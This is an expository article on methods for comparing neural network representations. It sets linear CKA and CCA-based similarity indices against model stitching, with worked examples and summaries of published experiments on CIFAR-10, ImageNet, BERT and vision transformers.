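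Wide layers are a problem for CKA too. For two layers of p independent random numbers each, compared on n images, linear CKA is roughly p/(n + p), which is 0.5 when there are as many units as images. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the ratio of features to samples among CKA's known biases.

### Can an index find the corresponding layer?

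To compare the indices, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check that researchers later also applied to stitching. When two networks with the same architecture are trained from different random weights, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each index was highest for the matching layer.

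| Index | Changes that leave the score unchanged | Correct layer found |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | Any invertible linear map | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | Any invertible linear map that keeps the same top directions | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | Any invertible linear map that keeps the same top directions | 15.1% |
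| PWCCA | Uniform scaling | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | Rotations and uniform scaling; for the predicting layer, any invertible linear map | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and uniform scaling | 99.3% |

Each network had nine layers, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Most of the CCA variants did no better. One did much worse, which suggests a systematic error. Layer width is a likely cause. If every position counts as a unit, the first layer has 16,384 units. Over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 16,384 random units would explain about a third of the variance in any other layer, so the widest layers can look most similar to every other layer.

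Results on transformers support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on translation models whose layers all had the same width, using 75,804 word tokens as examples. Every index now did far better than chance. For activations taken just after the attention or feed-forward step, PWCCA identified the right layer 96.1% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. The 2019 result is therefore strong evidence against using CCA on wide convolutional layers with few images, but much weaker evidence against CCA in general.

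The check also assumes that layers at the same depth are the most similar, which is plausible for two runs of one architecture. It only tests how an index ranks layers, so an index could pass even if all its scores were far too high.

Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, had similar early layers and less similar late ones, much as Lenc and Vedaldi had found by stitching networks trained on objects and scenes. They also compared trained networks with untrained ones, a control missing from the 2015 stitching experiment, and found much lower similarity.

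### What later benchmarks found

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) put 24 measures through six tests on image, language and graph networks, and no measure did well everywhere. Despite its earlier near-perfect score, CKA ranked first only for language when results were averaged over the tests; it ranked eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The CCA family was generally among the weaker measures. One test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. PWCCA passed it perfectly on the language model BERT but almost completely failed on the image network ResNet-18, the same contrast as in Kornblith and colleagues' results. *ReSi* is still used as a benchmark. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on it for new versions of CKA, some of which compare several layers at once.

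A measure's flexibility also affects what it can distinguish. In *Measuring the Measures* (2025), Wu, Saha and colleagues tested how well four measures, not including CKA, separate 35 image models into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Among the three that fit a map between models, an unrestricted linear map separated the families worst, and a soft one-to-one matching of units separated them best. A linear stitching layer is also flexible, so it may hide differences that a stricter comparison would show. However, the test assumes that different families should have different representations, and models of different design may have converged on similar ones.

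*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reports that linear CKA and two other measures ranked 27 representations similarly. Much of this agreement came from the large gap between trained models and simple controls. Without the controls, the measures disagreed substantially.

### Cheap scores, and what they leave out

The indices were attractive largely because they required little computation. Raghu and colleagues make this point against methods that train an extra network for each comparison, citing Lenc and Vedaldi as an example. Lenc's table of the Caffe network stitched to itself required 192 trained stitching layers and about 270 million image presentations. A researcher can fill the same table with CKA by running each image through the network once and doing some matrix arithmetic. CKA needs no labels or learning rate, and it involves no training that could stop at a bad map. It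 can also compare layers with different grid sizes without resizing them, which avoids a major source of doubt in the stitches between AlexNet and VGG-16.

A similarity index does not measure whether the rest of a network can use the features. Suppose that a receiver stores (10a, b) and its late layers use only b, while a sender stores (10a, c), where a, b and c are unrelated and have equal variance. Linear CKA is 0.9999 because the large shared feature dominates the dot products, but no stitching layer could make the stitched network work, since the sender has no information about b. The reverse can also happen. If the two representations are (a, b) and (10b, a), a stitching layer can convert one into the other perfectly, yet CKA is only 0.71.

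Trained networks may rarely be so extreme, but the similarity scores track behaviour only loosely. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and checked whether pairs with more similar last hidden layers also made more similar predictions. For ResNet-18 on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the correlation was 0.30 for CKA, 0.21 for SVCCA and 0.13 for PWCCA. The highest correlation among the 24 measures was 0.45, for the simple pairing of channels that Li and colleagues used in 2015. The papers that revived stitching in 2021 criticised CKA for this kind of gap between similarity scores and function.

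## How did stitching become a measure of similarity in 2021?

In June 2021, Bansal and colleagues at Harvard proposed stitching as a general way to compare representations and an alternative to similarity indices such as CKA. They presented the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The stitched networks of 2015 had joined senders and receivers trained on different data, and later ones had joined different designs. The Harvard experiments also varied the training method, label quality, number of training images and length of training.

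Bansal and colleagues asked whether all good networks are alike inside. In their "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internals, even if two networks differ only in their random starting weights. In their "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the novel that opens by calling all happy families alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them. If the second scenario is right, one good network's early layers should be able to replace another's with little loss of performance, and a better network's early layers should improve a worse network.

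### The stitching penalty

To test these predictions, Bansal and colleagues needed a number that compares a stitched network with the intact receiver. Let S be the family of maps allowed as stitching layers, and let err(f) be the share of test images that a network f classifies wrongly. For a sender's early layers φ and a receiver ψ'∘φ', the stitching penalty is

inf { err(ψ' ∘ E ∘ φ) : E in S } − err(ψ' ∘ φ').

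The "inf" (infimum) is the lowest error that maps in S can reach or come arbitrarily close to. If the intact receiver has an error of 6% and the best stitch has an error of 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. If another sender gives an error of 5%, the penalty is −1 point, so the receiver performs better with that sender's features than with its own.

In both the June text and the published version, Bansal and colleagues write that a sender is at least as good as the receiver's own layers if the penalty is "non-negative". This must be a slip, because a positive penalty means the stitched network makes more mistakes. A penalty of zero or below is the condition that fits their definition and experiments.

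In practice, they train one stitching layer and measure its error on the test images. Because the trained layer belongs to S, the measured penalty is an upper bound on the true penalty for that test set.

A penalty is also hard to interpret without knowing its family S. Adding maps to S can lower the infimum but never raise it, and a large enough family could turn almost any representation into any other. Bansal and colleagues checked this by widening the stitching layer from 1×1 to 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 filters, using two ResNet-18 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Widening the filters barely changed the error. This is only mildly reassuring, because the penalty between the two networks was already small with 1×1 filters, so it had little room to fall. Repeating the check with a poor sender would better show whether wider filters can do the recognition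 themselves.

### A 1×1 convolution between two normalisation layers

The stitching layer in these experiments has three parts: a batch normalisation layer, a 1×1 convolution and a second batch normalisation layer. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. It replaces a value z by

γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they are fixed, so the layer only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

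Bansal and colleagues included the normalisation layers only to make training easier. A sender's channels can differ greatly in scale, and gradient descent usually works better when its inputs have similar scales. When Lenc stitched a network to itself, imperfect training alone had raised the error by as much as 3.4 points. The normalisation layers don't enlarge the family of maps, because the three parts together still apply one matrix and one set of constants at every position.

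For CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues mostly used ResNet-18 with 64 channels in its first layer, so an early stitching layer had 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in its convolution. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50. They cut these networks only between residual blocks. In a vision transformer, the stitching layer was a 768 × 768 matrix.

### Other ways to judge a sender's features

Bansal and colleagues describe stitching as a compromise between using the sender's features unchanged and retraining every layer above them. Using the features unchanged is too strict a test because it fails even if two networks differ only in the order of their channels.

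Retraining the layers above the cut, or full fine-tuning, is too lenient a test of similarity. In a 2021 experiment, the first layers of an untrained ResNet-164 were frozen at their random values and new layers were trained on top. The result could be about as good as with a trained network's first layers, so the test failed to separate learned features from random ones. Yosinski and colleagues had run nearly the same test on an AlexNet-type network in 2014, but its accuracy was close to chance with three or more random layers. The results may differ because ResNet-164 has many more layers left to train, and its residual connections carry the input past the random ones. The 2014 network also had to separate ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which is harder than separating CIFAR-10's ten. Retraining therefore doesn't always hide the difference between learned and random features, but a researcher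 can't tell in advance when it will.

Another common test, the linear probe, trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations and uses its accuracy to measure the layer's quality. This works poorly for early layers, whose features may be very useful for recognition even though no weighted sum of them separates cats from dogs. An early layer of a very good network will usually score below a late layer of a mediocre one. In a stitched network, early features still pass through the receiver's later nonlinear layers, so they get the kind of processing they normally would. A probe also doesn't show whether one network could use another's features.

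### Four arguments against similarity indices

In the June text, Bansal and colleagues call stitching a "much better suited tool" than similarity indices for studying representations. In the published version, they write that it "can be a better suited tool" in various scenarios, a milder claim that their four arguments support.

**Irrelevant features.** An index compares everything in two layers, including features that the rest of the network ignores. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation. Suppose the original layer has 64 uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, and the noise features are independent and also have a variance of 1. Linear CKA divides the squared covariances between the two layers, which add up to 64, by a measure of each layer's own size. Comparing the layer with its noisy copy gives

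CKA = 64 / (√64 × √1064) = √(64/1064) ≈ 0.25.

The noisy copy contains the original layer unchanged, yet its CKA with the original is a quarter of the maximum. A stitching layer can give the 64 useful features a weight of one and the noise a weight of zero, which reproduces the original exactly and makes the penalty zero.

The example is less damaging to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Bansal and colleagues criticise in the same passage. CCA averages over the directions of the narrower layer, and all 64 of them can be matched perfectly in the noisy copy, so its score stays at 1. The score falls only if both layers contain noise. With 1,000 separate noise features in each layer, CCA and CKA both give 64/1064, or about 0.06, while stitching still works perfectly from either layer to the other.

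The size of the effect also depends on the noise being as strong as the useful features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, CKA is 0.999. The calculation proves that CKA can be badly wrong about usefulness, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained networks.

Stitching ignores features that are irrelevant to the task, so its result depends on which task somebody chooses. If the receiver only has to distinguish animals from objects, a sender that has lost every difference between cats and dogs could have a penalty of zero. The same sender would do badly with a receiver trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories. CKA needs no task, so its score does not depend on this choice. Bansal and colleagues accept the dependence as a drawback of stitching. They answer that networks tend to learn similar representations for many natural tasks, but that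 is one of the things stitching is supposed to test.

CKA gives the same score when two representations are swapped, so it cannot show that one is better. The stitching penalty depends on the direction and can be negative. Swapping the layers can also change projection-weighted CCA and an index based on linear regression, although Bansal and colleagues describe similarity indices in general as symmetric. But neither score reflects how well a network performs, so a difference between the two directions does not show which network has the more useful features.

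A low penalty in one direction is therefore evidence only that one representation covers the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formally requires good stitches in both directions for two representations to count as functionally similar with respect to a task.

Stitching measures similarity as a loss of accuracy, which is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8. A penalty of 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 means that replacing the receiver's early layers causes 300 extra mistakes on the 10,000 test images, or fewer if a better stitching layer exists.

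The penalty measures a difference in accuracy, though, not similarity. If the receiver and the stitched network each misclassify a different 10% of the images, the penalty is zero even though they disagree on 20% of the images. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, but instead of accuracy they measure how closely the stitched network's predicted probabilities match the receiver's on each image.

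Every comparison treats some changes to a representation as unimportant. CKA stays the same when the whole list of activations is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. If each channel at each position counts as a separate unit, shuffling the grid positions in the same way for every image is one of these rotations or reflections, so the shuffled layer has a CKA of exactly 1 with the original. But the shuffle destroys the spatial arrangement that the next convolutional layer needs, and a 1×1 stitching layer can't restore it because it doesn't move anything between positions.

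With stitching, the experimenter chooses the unimportant changes by choosing S. Let T be an invertible change to the sender's features. If T and its inverse are both in S, and applying two maps from S in turn always gives another map in S, then the maps E∘T are exactly the maps in S again, so

inf { err(ψ' ∘ E ∘ T ∘ φ) : E in S } = inf { err(ψ' ∘ E ∘ φ) : E in S }.

T therefore does not affect the penalty. If S contains only reorderings of channels, reordering the channels is the only change that never affects the penalty. If S contains all 1×1 affine maps, the penalty is unaffected by any invertible mixing of channels that is the same at every position.

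Bansal and colleagues call stitching's invariance much weaker than CKA's. It is narrower in one respect, because a 1×1 layer can't undo movement between positions, but broader in another, because the layer can undo the stretching of a single channel, which changes CKA. Each method ignores some changes that the other detects, so they can disagree in both directions even without any irrelevant features.

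### CKA and stitching on trained networks

The table compares the results of the two methods. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, except some in the first row.

| What differs between the networks | Linear CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Varies, can be 0 | Penalty of up to 3 points |
| Self-supervised or supervised training | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of up to 3 points |
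| Number of training images | As low as 0 | Features learned from more images lower the receiver's error |
| Number of channels | 0.7 to 0.9 | A wider sender lowers a narrower receiver's error, but not the reverse |
| Length of training | High | Features from later in training lower the error of a receiver from earlier in training |

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds, and could stitch each pair at every layer they tried with a small penalty. They called this property "stitching connectivity" and conjectured that it holds for almost all networks trained in the usual way, at least for natural architectures and data. Their examples ranged from a five-layer convolutional network to ResNet-164 and a vision transformer, and the result also held when the two networks had no training images in common. Csiszárik and colleagues independently reported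 similar results the same year.

**Training without labels.** The self-supervised network in the table learned with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same photograph. Only a simple linear classifier, added afterwards, learned from category labels. CKA showed a larger difference between this network and a supervised one than between two supervised networks with different seeds, but the stitching penalties were in the same range for both comparisons. Bansal and colleagues stitched the SimCLR and supervised networks in both directions, so the result is evidence that each network's representations can stand in for the other's.

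They repeated the comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-50, using networks trained with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods, SwAV and DINO, as senders and a supervised network as the receiver. The penalty was at most about 5 points. This is a strong result because the three methods learned their features without category labels, while the receiver's later layers were trained on features learned with labels.

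Bansal and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that self-supervised and supervised features differ only superficially, in directions that do not matter for classification. Athanasiadis and colleagues used a stricter version of stitching to compare the same kinds of network. They started from random noise and altered it until the sender's activations at the cut were almost the same as for a real photograph. They then trained the stitching layer on these artificial images to make the stitched network's response match the receiver's own. Because the sender's activations are almost the same for an artificial image and its matching photograph, no stitching layer can reproduce the receiver's responses to both if those responses are very different.

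With ordinary stitching, SimCLR and supervised ResNet-18 networks looked similar. Under the stricter test, agreement on ordinary test images fell more sharply for the SimCLR sender than for a supervised sender with a different seed. So the SimCLR features contain what the receiver needs for ordinary photographs, but the two networks differ in which images they treat as the same. Stitching with a classification loss barely detects that difference, and CKA's lower scores for SimCLR may partly reflect a real difference between the networks.

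Bansal and colleagues tested the prediction that better networks learn better versions of the same features. They trained senders on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched each one to a receiver trained on 10,000. The features learned from 25,000 images lowered the receiver's error. This was not guaranteed, because a network trained on more data could have learned complex features that the weaker network's later layers could not use.

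An extra trained layer might improve a network by itself, particularly if it learns from more images than the receiver did. The sender trained on 10,000 images is a useful control because it has the same kind of stitching layer but no advantage in data. In 2026, Mai and colleagues used a similar control for large vision transformers by stitching each network to itself. Stitches between different networks consistently did better than these self-stitches, so the extra layer could not explain their whole gain.

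CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0. The contrast with stitching is striking but not quite direct, because the receiver in the main stitching experiment was the network trained on 10,000 images. A CKA near 0 also doesn't require two layers to have nothing in common. Suppose they share 64 uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, and one of them has a single additional feature with a variance of 1,000. Then

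CKA = 64 / (√64 × √(64 + 1,000²)) ≈ 0.008,

and a stitching layer could still recover all 64 shared features. Bansal and colleagues do not establish whether something like this happened in their networks.

The same experiment showed which layers need the most data. All three senders did about equally well when joined after the first few layers, but in the middle of the network, features learned from fewer images were much worse. Bansal and colleagues used this result to make a prediction that didn't involve stitching. They trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first and last few layers (about half of the total), and trained the middle on the full training set. This network came within 2 or 3 points of one trained entirely on the full set. They did not report the opposite experiment, freezing the middle and retraining the ends, so it is uncertain how much the choice of layers mattered.

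The results for width followed the same pattern as those for data. CKA between a network with a quarter of the usual channels and one with twice the usual number was fairly high, and it didn't show that one set of features was better. It was lowest in the early layers, where the stitching penalty was small.

CKA and stitching give largely consistent results for training time. Bansal and colleagues stitched features from 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data to a receiver trained for 80. Features from later in training worked better, and the early layers settled first. The networks after 80 and 160 passes were also similar by CKA, though CKA doesn't show the direction of the improvement.

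Bansal and colleagues also trained senders on poorer labels and stitched them to a network trained on the correct ones. Some senders learned only to separate animals from objects, and others learned from data in which 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels were random. Except for the sender trained entirely on random labels, every sender's features in the first half of the network were as good as the receiver's own, but late layers depended more on the labels.

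The animal and object senders also help separate the effect of the categories from that of the photographs, which the 2015 experiment could not do. They were trained on the same photographs as the receiver, with only the labels changed. Changing the labels is therefore enough to make late features diverge, while early features remain interchangeable.

### What happens when the sender is untrained?

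Bansal and colleagues also ran the control missing from the 2015 experiment by stitching the early layers of a randomly initialised network to a trained receiver on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In late layers, the untrained sender had a high penalty, so the stitching layer could not do the recognition by itself. The small penalties between trained networks at these depths therefore required features the sender had learned. This control answers the worry that a stitching layer trained on labelled images could make any two networks look alike.

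In early layers, however, the untrained sender's penalty was low. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones. They found the same trend with CKA, which requires no training, so the stitching layer cannot be the only cause. A likely explanation is that random weighted sums of pixels tend to preserve the similarities between images, which are what CKA compares. If so, the trained and untrained networks have similar early representations because they receive the same photographs.

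The stitching layer gives random features another advantage, because a 1×1 convolution can combine the filters before it into weighted sums. Gavrikov and Keuper point out in *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) that such sums can produce any filter if there are enough random filters.

In the first layer, a small number of random filters can be enough. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, so 27 random filters are almost certain to be sufficient. ResNet-18 has 64 filters in its first layer, and versions for CIFAR-10 usually make them 3×3. A 1×1 layer placed directly after 64 random filters of this size could reproduce a trained network's first-layer filters exactly. In the experiments, normalisation and a ReLU come in between, so the copy would only be approximate.

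Gavrikov and Keuper also tested random filters in complete networks by freezing all the larger filters at their random starting values and training everything else. On CIFAR-10, architectures that have 1×1 convolutions after their larger filters, such as ResNet-50, lost less than 2 points of accuracy, while those without them lost at least 16. On ImageNet, ResNet-18, which lacks these convolutions, lost 35 points, and the networks that have them lost between 3 and 8.

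These networks could recombine their random filters at many depths, whereas a stitched network has only one layer that can do so. In a deep untrained sender, features pass through several random layers, each followed by a ReLU, before they reach the stitching layer, and one linear map cannot correct those earlier filters. This is consistent with the untrained sender's penalty rising with depth.

A trained sender's penalty is therefore best compared with that of an untrained sender at the same depth. For example, a trained sender might have a penalty of 1 point at both an early and a late cut, while an untrained sender has a penalty of 3 points at the early cut and 60 at the late one. Learning would then account for only 2 points at the early cut but 59 at the late one.

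Stitching at an early layer can fail between two good networks, even though it can succeed with an untrained sender. Csiszárik and colleagues' worst reported result came from stitching after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, where the stitched network kept only 80% of the receiver's accuracy. This may be partly because that layer normally has 16 filters, fewer than the 27 needed to produce every possible 3×3 colour filter. Mai and colleagues found that large vision transformers were hardest to stitch at shallow layers when they used the standard training methods.

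The perfect match at Conv1 and the near-perfect matches at Conv2 in the 2015 results are therefore weak evidence that the networks had learned the same thing, because an untrained sender might have matched almost as well. The differences between senders in deeper layers are more informative. The senders had similar designs and stitching layers, so only their training can explain why some did so much worse than others.

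The ResNet control does not show how an untrained AlexNet would have performed, because AlexNet's first layer has too few filters to produce every possible filter of the same size when combined. The retraining experiments of Yosinski and colleagues do not test this directly either, because their networks had no 1×1 layer to recombine the random filters before the ReLU.

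## Do stitching accuracy and similarity scores agree?

Bansal and colleagues applied stitching and CKA to the same pairs of trained networks and found that the two methods agreed in some cases but not others. Csiszárik and colleagues tracked CKA and other similarity indices while a stitching layer was learning, and also trained a stitching layer to lower CKA. Both groups presented their results at NeurIPS 2021.

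Their paper distinguishes two kinds of similarity that earlier work had often treated as one. Representational similarity is a statistical relation between two sets of activations, and indices such as CKA measure it. Functional similarity also involves the layers that produce and process the activations. Two representations are functionally similar if one network's late layers can perform their task with the other network's features.

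### Two ways to find the map

Csiszárik and colleagues treat stitching as a way to evaluate a map between two representations, regardless of how the map was found, and they compare two ways of finding it.

The first is direct matching, which uses only the activations. Let A be a table of the sender's activations, with one column per channel and one row for each grid position in each image, and let B be the same table for the receiver. Direct matching looks for the matrix M that minimises

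‖AM − B‖,

the square root of the sum of squared errors. The solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If no channel of A is a weighted sum of the others, A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, and the calculation is ordinary linear regression carried out for all the receiver's channels at once. An extra column of ones in A supplies the added constants. There is plenty of data for this. A layer with a 16 × 16 grid gives 12.8 million rows for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the networks trained on CIFAR-10 in these experiments have at most 256 channels per layer.

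A stricter version, called Procrustes matching, requires M to be a rotation or reflection. It also has an exact solution, M = UVᵀ, where AᵀB = USVᵀ is a singular value decomposition. In the earlier example, the sender stores (a, b) and the receiver stores (2b, a). Unrestricted least squares finds the perfect map. If a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Procrustes matching swaps the two numbers but cannot double b. For the image (3, 1), it gives the receiver (1, 3) instead of (2, 3), so the receiver's answer is 2.5 instead of 2.

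The second way is task loss matching, which trains the stitching layer through the receiver's late layers, as Lenc and Vedaldi did. Csiszárik and colleagues changed the target, however. Instead of the correct labels, they used the receiver's own output probabilities as "soft labels" and minimised

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the intact receiver gives to category k and qₖ is the stitched network's. If the receiver gives a photograph of a dog a 70% chance of being a cat, the stitched network has to learn the same mistake. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried the correct labels and found that the results were highly correlated. Athanasiadis and colleagues later found that the two targets can lead to different results, so the choice may matter in other experiments.

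### Stitching networks that differ in their random start

For their main experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues trained Tiny-10, a simple ten-layer convolutional network, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where they averaged 86.6% and 92.0% accuracy. They trained a third architecture, Inception V1, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as whether the person is smiling. They then stitched pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights at matching layers, and averaged the results over ten runs. They report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

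Task loss matching was nearly perfect on most of ResNet-20 and worked at every layer of Tiny-10. The worst result was 80% relative accuracy after ResNet-20's first convolutional layer, a drop of about 18 percentage points.

Direct matching did fairly well in almost all of Tiny-10 and in the early and middle blocks of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers. Task loss matching found a suitable linear map at those layers, but the map with the smallest squared error was not good enough for the late layers. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen a milder version of this in AlexNet, where the map that best reproduced the features was not the best one for classification.

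Csiszárik and colleagues found that giving more weight to errors in large activations clearly improved direct matching on Tiny-10. This makes sense because they cut the network just before a ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and makes errors among strongly negative values harmless. They also tried weighting each error by how strongly the receiver's output responds to that activation. This gave no consistent improvement, even though it seems closer to what matters.

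The CelebA results need a different baseline because most of the 40 labels are unbalanced. Always giving the more common answer has a relative accuracy of 87.6%. Stitches between two CelebA networks reached at least 99.8% with task loss matching and 98.7% with direct matching. When the sender was trained on ImageNet instead, task loss matching gave 99.8% at the earliest cut and 97.0% at the latest. Csiszárik and colleagues describe the latter as a drop of only 3%, but that is about a quarter of the 12.4 points by which the receiver itself exceeds the baseline.

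In another experiment, they made ResNet-20 up to four times as wide. Relative accuracy was already high at the normal width and rose further in wider networks. Morcos and colleagues had found the same trend with a similarity index, so the two kinds of measure agree on the effect of width.

### Why the starting point matters

Training on the task loss can stop at a poor map, so Csiszárik and colleagues started it from the least-squares map. A random starting matrix gives the receiver's late layers activations unlike any they were trained on, and small improvements from there may lead only to a poor map. The least-squares map gives them activations similar to those they were trained on, so training only has to correct the errors that affect the receiver's output.

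To test this, they trained 50 stitching layers from random starts and 50 from the least-squares map between the same two Tiny-10 networks. At the second layer, relative accuracy varied by tens of percentage points after random starts but was consistently good after least-squares starts. At the fourth, sixth and eighth layers, the published histograms show differences of only about one point, so a random start is a serious problem only at some layers.

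Two stitching layers can both work well and still differ. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of matrices M₁ and M₂ trained from different random starts, keeping only those with a relative accuracy of at least 80%, and tested the mixtures λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂. The mixtures worked about as well as the originals on most layers, but often did worse on the first three. In those early layers, training had found separate solutions to the same problem, so the weights of one successful stitching layer are weak evidence about how the two networks' channels correspond.

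### What happens to the indices during training

Csiszárik and colleagues then started from the least-squares map at Tiny-10's third layer, trained it with task loss matching, and measured how similar its output was to the receiver's own activations during training. The stitched network's predictions moved closer to the receiver's, but CKA fell. So did R², which measures how much of the receiver's activations the map reproduces.

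Training could only lower R², because the least-squares map has the highest R² of any linear map on the data used to fit it. The change in CKA is more informative because the least-squares map does not maximise CKA. But both changes were small. In the published plots, CKA stays between 0.87 and 0.94 and R² between 0.95 and 0.97, which most researchers would call high. The experiment shows that the indices can fall as a stitch improves, but not that they would be low for a good stitch.

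CCA could not track the stitching layer's training, because the layer is normally an invertible linear map, which leaves the CCA score unchanged. SVCCA scores fluctuated without tracking performance.

### Lowering CKA on purpose

The disagreement was larger in the next experiment. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet to itself, starting the stitching layer as the identity map so that the stitched network was initially an exact copy of the original. They then trained the layer for two passes through the data to keep the network's performance while making CKA between the layer's input and output as low as possible. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed.

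For comparison, ordinary stitches between different ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. By this measure, the network was less similar to a version of itself that worked equally well than to a network with different starting weights.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has 64 uncorrelated features with equal variance, and the late layers ignore one of them. Multiplying this feature by s changes no answer, but CKA with the original becomes

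(63 + s²) / (√64 × √(63 + s⁴)).

This is 1 for s = 1, about 0.20 for s = 10, and approaches 1/8 as s grows. Late layers in real networks may not ignore any feature completely, but they only need to be fairly insensitive to it.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving even one image's activations far enough from the rest can have this effect, because they then dominate the comparison. For n images and p uncorrelated features of equal variance, their formula gives a limit for CKA of about (√p)/n as a typical image's activations move farther away. With 64 features and 10,000 images, that limit is about 0.0008, even though the activations of the other 9,999 images are unchanged.

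Davari and colleagues also retrained a whole network instead of adding a stitching layer. They trained it to keep its original outputs while reaching chosen CKA values between its layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9% on CIFAR-10. Versions trained to maximize CKA between all layers reached 85.5%, and versions trained to minimize it reached 85.4%. They could even make the table of CKA values look like a Christmas tree with little loss of accuracy. One network trained for high CKA had moved a group of images from one category far away from the others, which is the kind of change their formula describes.

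Nobody normally trains a network to change its CKA, so these experiments show what can happen but not how often it does. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they study may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures, particularly when little is known about how a model was trained.

### High CKA with features that do not work

CKA can also be high when the receiver fails. Rotating all the activations together does not change CKA, but a trained network's late layers are fitted to one orientation. In the two-number example, the receiver's features for the image (3, 1) are (2, 3), and the receiver subtracts half the first feature from the second to get 2. Rotating all features by 180° gives (−2, −3) and an answer of −2. CKA between the original and rotated features is exactly 1, but the receiver gets the sign wrong for every image with a non-zero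 answer.

Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that CKA is not suitable for choosing a map. Rotating any map with the best possible CKA produces infinitely many others with the same score, and most of them do not work. However, a trained stitching layer could reverse the rotation, so this does not show that stitching can fail when CKA is high. That would require the sender to lack something the receiver needs.

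Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that CKA can miss this kind of information loss in a real network. They deleted principal components, which are directions sorted by variance, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted the change as detectable once a score showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models with different random seeds. CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that judged whether sentences were positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The distance left after Procrustes matching reached the threshold when about 85% of the components were deleted and the classifier's accuracy was 70%.

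A linear map cannot restore a deleted direction, so a receiver that depends on that direction would probably perform poorly. The evidence for this is indirect because Ding and colleagues tested a new classifier rather than a stitched network.

### Fewer directions and fewer connections

To learn how the useful information is arranged, Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted the stitching layer, limiting its rank to 4, 8 or 16 in one experiment. A layer of rank 4 reduces the sender's channels to four weighted sums and computes all the receiver's channels from those. For direct matching, the best map of a given rank keeps the directions that account for the most variance in the fitted activations, while task loss matching can keep whichever directions help the receiver most.

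At the same rank, task loss matching was more accurate than direct matching. For example, a receiver might store (10a, b), where a and b have equal variance, and use only b in its late layers. A direct match of rank 1 keeps 10a, because dropping it would add a hundred times as much squared error as dropping b, so the late layers get nothing they can use. Task loss matching keeps b. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about indices such as SVCCA that discard low-variance directions as noise. Such directions are not always important, since Raghu and colleagues had reduced a layer of 512 units to 25 directions with almost no loss of accuracy, but low variance alone doesn't show that a direction is unimportant.

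In the other experiment, a penalty on the size of the stitching layer's weights pushed many of them to zero. If each channel in one network had a single counterpart in the other, the layer would need very few of its connections. The table gives Csiszárik and colleagues' example results for Tiny-10.

| Direct matching: weights equal to zero | Relative accuracy | Task loss matching: weights equal to zero | Relative accuracy |
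|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 0% | 97.7% |
| 56.5% | 83.4% | 44.9% | 96.1% |
| 79.8% | 63.6% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| 97.4% | 11.6% | 96.8% | 77.4% |

Direct matching failed when 80% to 90% of the weights were zero. Its last result, 11.6%, is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. Task loss matching lost only 6 points with 84% of the weights at zero, and was still far better than guessing with 97% at zero.

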